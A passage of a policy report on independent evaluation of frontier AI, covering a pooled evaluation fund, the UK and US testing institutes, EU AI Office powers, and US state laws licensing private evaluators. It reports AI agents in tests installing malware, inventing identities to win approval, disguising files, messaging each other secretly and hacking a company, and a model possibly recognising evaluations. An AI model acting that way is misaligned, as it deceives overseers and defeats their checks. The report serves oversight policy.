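| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, financial audits, appeals | $3m |

The largest developer has a new model that needs a cyber evaluation, and five evaluators hold a licence for such work. The committee excludes one because it also consults for the developer and another because it has no free staff. It rejects one of the three remaining plans as technically weak and picks the cheaper of the other two, at $2 million. Whether or not the evaluator finds a serious problem, the fund pays it $0.6 million when it has collected its data, $0.8 million when it delivers the evidence and $0.6 million for the final report.

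At that price the core account covers 13 evaluations. Repeating a random fifth of them, the rate used in Gujarat, would add two or three more. If each repeat cost $0.5 million, together they would take at most $1.5 million from the reserve.

The largest developer supplies 60 per cent of the fund's money. If contributions are voluntary, as they would be at first under Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, that developer can cut the fund's budget by more than half by leaving. A compulsory levy prevents it from withdrawing its money.

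### How they compare with Gujarat

Both proposals stop the firm from choosing and paying its own evaluator. They differ from the Gujarat package in how they assign and check evaluators. A committee that awards contracts needs some discretion, because evaluators have different skills, but developers could lobby it and evaluators would have reason to please it. Drawing lots among the evaluators with acceptable plans would reduce both problems.

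Back-checks are harder to copy. Kalkar and her colleagues want the licensing body to review some evaluations at random, but they would fund repeat tests only in response to documented risks or evidence, whereas in Gujarat the colleges might repeat any reading. Koivula and Tlaie support having a second person check the work but do not propose random repeat tests.

Even a random repeat would be less informative for the fund than it was for the researchers in Gujarat. There, a college could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method. Two competent AI teams may get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities, or because the developer changed the safeguards between the tests. A bonus for matching the second result might therefore reward conventional methods more than accuracy. Kalkar and her colleagues propose paying evaluators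 for following an approved plan, which is easier to check but rewards diligence rather than accuracy.

The plants in Gujarat also cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on an honest report. A fund has no power to act on one, and Kalkar and her colleagues leave that to regulators and courts. If the fund is voluntary, though, there might be nobody with a duty to act.

Research money funded the experiment's pool, so the experiment did not test a levy or show how hard companies would fight one. Kalkar and her colleagues want a public body to approve the fund's budget, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, which would expose the fund to the same kind of cuts. But they also ask for advance payment and large enough reserves, which would soften a sudden cut.

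Their proposal handles the problem in the PIP case better. The evaluator would say what it needs to see, the licensing body would judge whether the request was proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes with the developer.

### Too few evaluators

Random assignment and rotation work best when there are plenty of evaluators. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were working in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the new system than it could use. AI has perhaps a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and fewer in any one specialism. Kalkar and her colleagues add that qualified evaluators overlap heavily with developers' staff and contractors and often share their views about risk. Pooling fees does not remove the influence of an evaluator's friendships or hopes of a job at the company.

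With only three qualified cyber evaluators, rotation soon returns a developer to its first one. Frequent changes also waste what an evaluator has learned about a developer's systems. Duflo and her colleagues accept that assignments of more than a year may be better where learning about a client is expensive. Having so few evaluators may do the most harm to discipline. Gujarat's regulator could strike off an auditor and still have dozens left, but a body that struck off one of three cyber evaluators would lose a third of its capacity, so it would probably hesitate.

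Supporters can reply that unreliable funding contributes to the shortage. Koivula and Tlaie describe small organisations that depend on AI companies or on unpredictable philanthropy, and steady income would help them hire. Kalkar and her colleagues would also pay for training and let specialists bid together under one accountable lead.

These measures would take years to produce experienced evaluators, and developers can compete to hire the same people. A large levy collected too early might mostly raise existing evaluators' prices or pay for superficial tests. It seems wiser to start compulsory assignment in fields where several evaluators already qualify, and to spend more of the early money on training and repeat tests than the $4 million and $6 million in the example.

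## The British and American government testing institutes

Britain and the United States pay for some AI testing with public money, so a developer cannot punish these testers by withholding a fee, as a factory in Gujarat could. Each country set up an institute for this work in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Neither institute had a legal right to see a model when it began, and neither had gained one by mid-November 2026. They test what developers agree to show them, and ministers or officials can change their instructions without a vote in Parliament or Congress. In September 2026 the American government asked two developers to keep new models from the British institute.

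### Britain: from safety to security

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 to study the most capable models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. In October 2024, AISI described its mission as "to equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". At that time, its tests covered four areas: misuse (mainly for chemical, biological and cyber attacks), systems that act autonomously, developers' safeguards, and effects on society, such as whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs.

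On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and narrow its focus. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists.

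Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which was closer to the truth than the new name suggests. AISI's October 2024 list of priorities did not mention bias, and its team on societal effects had already begun to look at criminal misuse. The announcement had more effect on later work, because researchers who suspected that a model treated some group of users unfairly would now have trouble justifying a study of it. A minister set this limit in a speech, so another minister could remove it the same way.

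The same announcement included an agreement between the government and Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, so AISI's parent department wanted something from a company whose models AISI tests.

### America: new instructions and less publication

The American institute also began as the AI Safety Institute. President Biden's administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security" (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

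Unlike the British government, which had changed what its institute studied, the American government mostly changed whom its institute, CAISI, was supposed to help. CAISI now describes itself as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI. The Commerce Department also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which gives it a reason to side with the companies it evaluates. But Tom's Hardware judged that its core work, testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, had stayed much the same.

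The White House has since interfered more directly. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April 2026, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took down part of a web page about CAISI's testing agreements without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. This may be why the public heard CAISI's favourable verdict on the Fable 5 safeguards from Anthropic, the company under review.

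CAISI seems to have had little influence inside the government either. Transformer reports that the institute's staff tested Anthropic's model days before CAISI's parent department imposed export controls, but that the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers.

It is also small. According to Transformer, its funding for 2026 is about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

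### What the developers agree to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the American institute in August 2024, giving it access to new models before and after release. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that the British and American institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and the two earlier agreements were revised to match the Trump administration's priorities.

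CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of models that were still unreleased. Under the agreements:

- CAISI can assess a model before the public gets it, and again afterwards.
- Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.
- Staff from other agencies can take part, and testing can happen in classified settings.

The versions without safeguards make elicitation easier, because a refusal can hide an ability.

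CAISI's announcement speaks of "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can release a model whatever the testers find. The same goes for AISI's agreements.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added another voluntary arrangement, under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. The White House finalised the details in August but had not released them when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what the developers had been asked to do or whether they had done it.

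### AISI's tests in the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and then rewrote files to make them look harmless. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. AISI said it had not previously seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

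AISI often removes many of a model's usual restrictions for its tests, so the episode is better evidence of what Mythos could do than of what an ordinary customer would see.

AISI made the behaviour public even though it depends on Anthropic for models and the episode reflected badly on its own precautions. That is decent evidence of independence in practice, but publication was easier than usual because developers were disclosing similar incidents that summer. OpenAI reported that its agents had secretly exchanged messages during a cyber test and that one later tried to hack another company, and Anthropic and Meta also reported incidents. AISI passes its findings to developers, who can use them to strengthen their safeguards.

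Its finding about GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks is probably better evidence, because it was awkward for OpenAI, which was launching the model as safer than the last one.

### Models withheld from AISI in September 2026

Anthropic did not give AISI the next version of Mythos, Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the company's explanation that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

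The Americans had a respectable reason. Some of these models can break into computer systems, and a senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. He said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI had tested Astra before its release, which fits his account only if the US government had already finished its own review.

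Anthropic's refusal came soon after AISI had publicised alarming behaviour by an earlier Mythos model. The White House's request is enough to explain the refusal, and Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the newer model. But under a voluntary agreement, a developer could also withhold a model in retaliation for an unwelcome finding, and an outsider would have difficulty distinguishing retaliation from compliance with a government request.

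Unlike the nuclear inspectors whom Iran shut out, AISI had no breach of an agreement to report, so its position was weaker in that respect. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee and pointed to the models that AISI could still test.

In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not name them all. His mention of Gemini did not show that AISI had access to Mythos 5.1, because Gemini is Google's and the White House's reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan was confident about access but conceded that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

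### The argument for public evaluators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the case. It compares nine auditing systems, nearly all American, including those for aircraft certification, company accounts, medical software and the cyber security of nuclear plants. For each system, it examines who designed the audit, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

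Public bodies did more of this work where the information was sensitive, a firm's claims were expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They also did more in industries with few firms. In aviation, they were heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the security information, and public bodies only supervised the auditors.

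Frontier AI meets all four conditions, and a handful of firms dominate it. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to participate directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. They would have private firms do much of the remaining work under public oversight, including auditing a developer's management and security and testing models without access to their inner workings.

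This is a sensible division, but the evidence for it is limited. The study shows who audits in each industry but, as it states, does not show how well they do it. It assumes that an arrangement works if the auditor's strengths match the industry's needs. Its aviation example is a reason for caution, because the Federal Aviation Administration knew little about the 737 MAX's new flight-control system.

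AISI has made the narrower argument that a state evaluator can design tests around secret intelligence about what terrorists or hostile governments are trying to do. Congressman Josh Gottheimer made a similar point in November 2026 when he said that private testers lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

The American institute had already tried a mixed arrangement. In February 2025 it authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly sells training data to AI developers, to evaluate models on its behalf. The arrangement could help smaller firms get tested, but developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so a firm could withhold a bad one. The planned tests covered mathematics, reasoning and coding, not the dangerous capabilities that Stein and colleagues wanted public bodies to examine.

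### Objections: politics, goodwill and pay

Public funding removes one conflict of interest but leaves others. The British government wanted Anthropic's help with economic growth, and Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's main purpose is to promote growth, which can clash with CAISI's safety work. A government may also want to keep a finding secret because it concerns a weapon or would embarrass a national champion. When a government stops studying a subject, as Britain's did with bias, private and academic researchers may be the only ones left to study it. That is a good reason to have both government and non-government evaluators, even if one kind is better on average.

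The institutes' reliance on developers' goodwill is a weak argument for using private evaluators instead, since most of them also need a developer's permission. A parliament can give a public body a right of access, though the September episode suggests that Britain would struggle to enforce such a right against an American company if the US government objected.

Government pay makes hiring difficult, but both institutes have coped better than one might expect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing leading technical people into government for less than they could earn privately. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. Hiring enough people may be harder. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States or the EU might need hundreds.

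Burns's removal shows how politics can make recruitment harder. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but White House officials then objected to his ties with Anthropic. The people who know most about frontier models have usually worked for the companies that build them. If a director can lose his post over ties to one of these companies even after giving up his shares, others will hesitate to apply.

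Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The difference probably partly reflects AISI's larger staff and budget. It is weak evidence about skill because developers write these documents and much of CAISI's work may be classified.

### Proposals for legal powers

On 18 November 2026 the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a list of ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work but warns that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". Voluntary cooperation also doesn't ensure that a developer will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

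The committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block a release. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI. Keeping the two bodies apart has some advantages. Developers may speak more freely to testers who cannot punish them, and AISI itself wrote in 2024 that evaluation was too young a science to certify a system as safe. But the regulator would depend on AISI's evidence, so AISI would need secure access too.

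The government had meanwhile chosen a smaller step. On 19 October it tabled an amendment on AI incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with consultation and detailed rules to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Commentators disagree about how far it reaches. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads it as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise them if they refuse. Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, describes it in *Cyber security* as a power to gather information after an incident in which someone has lost "oversight or control" of an agent. Both could be right if the broad powers apply only after such an incident, but then the clause would not help AISI test a model before release. When an MP asked what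 the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with an example.

In the United States, the most ambitious of the recent proposals would give the power to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, rather than to CAISI. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit certain models to the NSA, which would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30 more. A release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. A cut in the reviewers' budget could therefore lead to a model being released without anyone deciding that it was safe. An intelligence agency also seems less likely than a standards institute to publish its findings.

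Other bills would strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its present tasks into law and authorise $20 million for it, modestly more than it has now. A larger draft bill proposed $100 million and a role in licensing private evaluators. A legal mandate would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI, but no harder to remove its director or limit what it publishes unless Congress added protections against that. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because President Trump will still be in office.

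## The European AI Office and its scientific panel

AISI and CAISI test what developers agree to show them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. A panel of 60 outside experts can warn the Office about a dangerous model, but only the Commission can demand access for evaluators, restrict the model's availability or fine the developer. As of early December 2026, the Commission was known to have used these powers only to request information.

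### What the AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on "providers", the companies that develop general-purpose models and offer them in the EU. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

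Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that are meant to escalate:

- *Information (Article 91).* The Commission can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance.
- *Evaluation (Article 92).* The AI Office can test the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may do so when the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.
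- *Measures (Article 93).* The Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 adds fines, including fines for refusing access. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

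*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, sets out the detailed rules on access. The Commission may ask for access to source code, the machines that host the model, and the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine what it can do). It may ask for every level of access that the company's own staff have. It can also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot watch the tests and prepare for the next round.

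In urgent cases the Commission can stop a model from reaching the market on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law, whereas AISI has no comparable power.

### From an alert to a measure

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

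Suppose some members come to believe that a model already available in Europe can help amateurs break into hospital networks. Their alert would go through these steps:

| Step | Who decides | The panel's part |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the alert | Panel members, on their own initiative | Sets out the facts and reasons |
| Vote | The panel, by at least 31 of its 60 members | Decides |
| Response, within two weeks | The AI Office, which acts or closes the alert | Supplies more information if asked |
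| Demand for documents (Article 91) | The Commission | Three members advise |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting a board of member states | Three members advise; the Commission may also appoint members as evaluators |
| Restriction, withdrawal or other measure (Article 93) | The Commission | Three members advise |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission, after giving the provider at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings | No set role |

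The Office does not have to take the later steps in order, and it may talk to the provider before demanding access or measures. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

The panel can send an alert without permission, but that is the only decision it makes. The Office must respond within two weeks, but the period starts only when the alert is "complete", and the Office can delay that by asking for more information. The rules do not require the Office to explain why it has closed an alert, although they do require it to give reasons when it refuses to obtain documents for the panel.

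The panel also cannot obtain a company's files itself. A member leading one of its tasks can ask the Office to obtain documents, but only with the authorisation of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The member must show that the task cannot be done without the documents. The Office can refuse. If it agrees, only the lead member and the task's contributors see the documents. Members who suspect that a company has hidden a danger may therefore have to rely on public evidence or information from insiders.

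The Commission says a majority vote is needed because of the consequences an alert could have for a provider. That is a fair reason, but the vote may delay warnings in narrow fields. To issue an alert, a specialist in biological weapons would need the votes of 30 colleagues, most of whom know less about the subject.

### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) opened the search for members in June 2025. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience. The Commission tried to choose one to three nationals of each country in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. At least four fifths of the members must come from those countries. Terms last two years and the Commission can renew them.

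The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists all the members, most of whom work in universities. Eleven come from outside the European Economic Area, one fewer than the maximum. They include Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, and Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair, but the Commission makes the formal appointments.

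Panel members may not be employed by any AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Each member must also publish a declaration of interests that covers close family where relevant. The Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The ban does not cover past jobs. Brundage used to work at OpenAI, and the rules set no waiting period for former employees of AI companies. A waiting period would have excluded some of the people who know most about how these companies work.

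The rule is less clear about contracts held by a member's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The rule would stop him from taking a job with either company, but its wording concerns the expert's own contracts, not those of an organisation the expert runs. The 2026 rules for people who carry out Article 92 evaluations are broader. The Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, but these ties do not automatically disqualify an evaluator.

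The Commission pays panel members who lead or contribute to tasks that the AI Office has requested, and it reimburses their travel. The rules provide no fee for alerts that members initiate themselves. This arrangement keeps industry money out, but it gives members a financial reason to favour the Office's questions over their own.

The panel also has close ties to the body it advises. The Office and another Commission department provide its secretariat, which must agree to its rules of procedure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names Alessandro Abate of Oxford as the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, and he appears to be the same Alessandro Abate who sits on the panel. If so, he both gives the Office scientific support and votes on alerts addressed to it. Such ties may help the panel write advice that officials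 can use, but they leave it much less independent of the Commission than of AI companies.

### When outsiders must test a model

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. The commitment to outside evaluation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Meta did not, so it has to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the Office.

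A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. There are two exemptions:

- *A similarly safe model.* The company can skip outside testing for a risk if the new model is at least as safe, on that risk, as one that it has already assessed.
- *No available evaluator.* The company can go ahead if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

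The first exemption is sensible for small updates, but the company makes the comparison itself, at least initially. The second could become important because there are so few evaluators, and it gives developers little reason to help new ones get started. Without it, however, a handful of busy evaluators could hold up a release.

The Code also requires companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, but defines appropriate access and information less precisely.

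### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three cumulative levels to make "appropriate" more concrete, and matches them to three standards named in the Code.

| | AL1, "best practice" | AL2, "state of the art" | AL3, "more innovative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box: evaluators enter prompts and read answers and reasoning; they can also use versions without safety training and switch off filters | Grey-box: evaluators can also train the model on their own data and see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | White-box: evaluators can also examine and change the model's internal calculations |
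| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Also the methods of internal tests and the settings used in the released product | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Very large gains, or when the release decision depends on the result |

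Deeper access mainly reduces the risk that an evaluator will miss something. An evaluator limited to prompts can try only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. If a model has a hidden ability, an evaluator with deeper access may be able to bring it out through further training or detect it in the model's internal calculations. Seeing the model's output probabilities also gives a steadier measurement from fewer trials, which helps when time is short.

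Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they evaluated it in 2025. Their evaluation therefore falls below AL1, the scheme's lowest level, which requires 20 business days. SecureBio's four days with Astra would also be too short.

More time alone might not have settled the main doubt about Sonnet 4.5. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full internal reports and transcripts could help distinguish good behaviour from awareness of being tested. AL3 includes these, as well as the access evaluators would need to look for signs of that awareness inside the model.

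The short test does not prove that Anthropic broke the Code. If Anthropic could show that Sonnet 4.5 was similarly safe to an earlier model on a given risk, it did not need an outside test of that risk. The levels are also one interpretation of a vague text, based on what companies had made public.

Developers can reasonably object to AL3 because evaluators who can examine a model's internals might leak valuable secrets. Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can keep the weights on its own servers or have evaluators work on site, and they think AL2 is already feasible. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a proprietary model. The Commission's rules allow it to demand that access and more, provided the access suits the evaluation's purpose.

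### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had to comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only hold technical dialogues with them about how they assessed and reduced risks. By 31 July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the hacking incidents involving their AI agents. A Commission official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said they did so before the incidents became public.

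The Office sent its first formal requests for information that August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes a marked change from the earlier cooperative approach.

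One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Office can use the questions about external evaluation to check whether companies that signed the Code are keeping their promise.

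Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests in October without naming the companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report, which Constantin had not verified, that the companies included OpenAI and Anthropic and that the Office had found their voluntarily supplied documents insufficient. If the report is right, the requests show a practical advantage of legal powers, because a government institute without such powers could only have asked again.

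The panel met on 9 October to discuss AI systems that had escaped control. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* attributes the information requests to the panel's advice, but the first requests went out more than five weeks before the meeting. Members may have given advice earlier, since they first met in the summer. The Commission's account of the October meeting mentions no qualified alert.

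The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic also raises a legal problem, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover them. A Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents attacked.

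The official's reading fits the Act's purpose. An exemption that lets companies experiment freely does not obviously protect them when a model under test breaks into somebody else's systems. But under the text, the exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market, and an escape is not a sale or a release. The exemption is also weaker if the model was already on the market when it was tested. A court may have to settle the point, which matters well beyond these incidents. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but if the lawyers are right, the Commission might have to wait until release to demand an evaluation.

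### Compulsion and its limits

Access is a strong argument for legal powers, because an Article 92 evaluator doesn't need the developer's invitation. The Commission chooses the evaluator, and the developer can object on grounds such as a conflict of interest but cannot pick a replacement. Refusing access could harm the developer far more than a critical report would.

The powers do less to make findings public. AISI could publish its finding about Astra, but experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must keep confidential information secret. The rules on their appointment also give them no right to publish. The panel's opinions are public by default, but the Commission can withhold them to protect trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union". The list of documents to be published does not specifically mention alerts, so the public might never hear of an alert that the Office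 closed.

The Commission's political discretion is a more serious weakness. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy, so the institution that could withdraw an American company's model also negotiates with the American government. It could decline to act for reasons unrelated to the model's safety, and nobody outside the Commission can make it open an evaluation. On the other hand, a decision to withdraw a product affects many people and needs a body that can defend it in court, which sixty part-time experts would be poorly placed to do.

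A shortage of qualified experts may limit the Office sooner than politics does, because a right to inspect model weights is of little use without people who know what to look for. In May 2026 Christoph described the unit that supervises the most advanced models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. Meanwhile the EU has given the Office more to supervise, including AI systems built into the largest online platforms. It has invited bids for outside technical help, including one contract on the safety and security of AI agents, but contractors would have to come from the same small pool.

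Christoph also points to the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers under that law and later opened others, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The absence of fines by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to act.

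The AI Office may also be unable to evaluate some models, because the Act mainly covers those that companies offer in the EU. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. A developer could delay its European release to avoid an evaluation, though it would lose customers.

The panel can have influence even though its role is advisory. The ILO's experts also gave non-binding opinions, and their authority grew because governments and courts could read those opinions and respond to them. The panel can start an alert without permission and force the Office to answer it, which is a useful power if people outside the Commission can see the result. The Commission could strengthen this power with little effort by publishing each alert, with confidential information removed, and its reasons for closing any that it does not pursue.

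## Licensed private evaluators in American law

American legislators have mostly worked on a system in which a public authority licenses private evaluators, called *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), and developers hire them. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission can choose who evaluates a model and can fine a developer that refuses access. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws for approving IVOs but did not require any developer to use one. Illinois required the largest developers to commission an audit every year but created no licence for the auditors. A bill in Congress would combine licensing with mandatory audits.

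### The model and its incentive

The idea's most active promoter is Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored California's bill. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) states that philanthropists fund the organisation and that it takes no corporate donations, including from AI developers. State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, argued that outside experts could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). That is a sensible reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, since they would soon be out of date, but it does not explain why a developer would volunteer to be tested.

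CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which records successive versions of the bill, describes an early draft under which California's Attorney General would have designated private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise.

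Legislators dropped the presumption. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A developer can still present the audit in court, but the court decides how much weight to give it.

The final bill also dropped the commission that was to write the standards. In June 2026 the bill still provided for this commission, with two of its seven members coming from businesses that develop or deploy AI. The commission would have published a minimum standard for obeying state law and an advanced one for exceeding it. Trade associations opposed that version. Under the final law, an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, considers standards written by others, and each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers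 from competing AI companies. The Senate approved the final version 37 to 0.

### The state laws compared

California passed a companion law, AB 1405, which requires auditors to register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the text of the Illinois law, SB 315.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
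|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | Government Operations Agency, under criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The same agency, through a registry due by 1 January 2029 | Nobody; the developer picks a third party with "demonstrated competence" |
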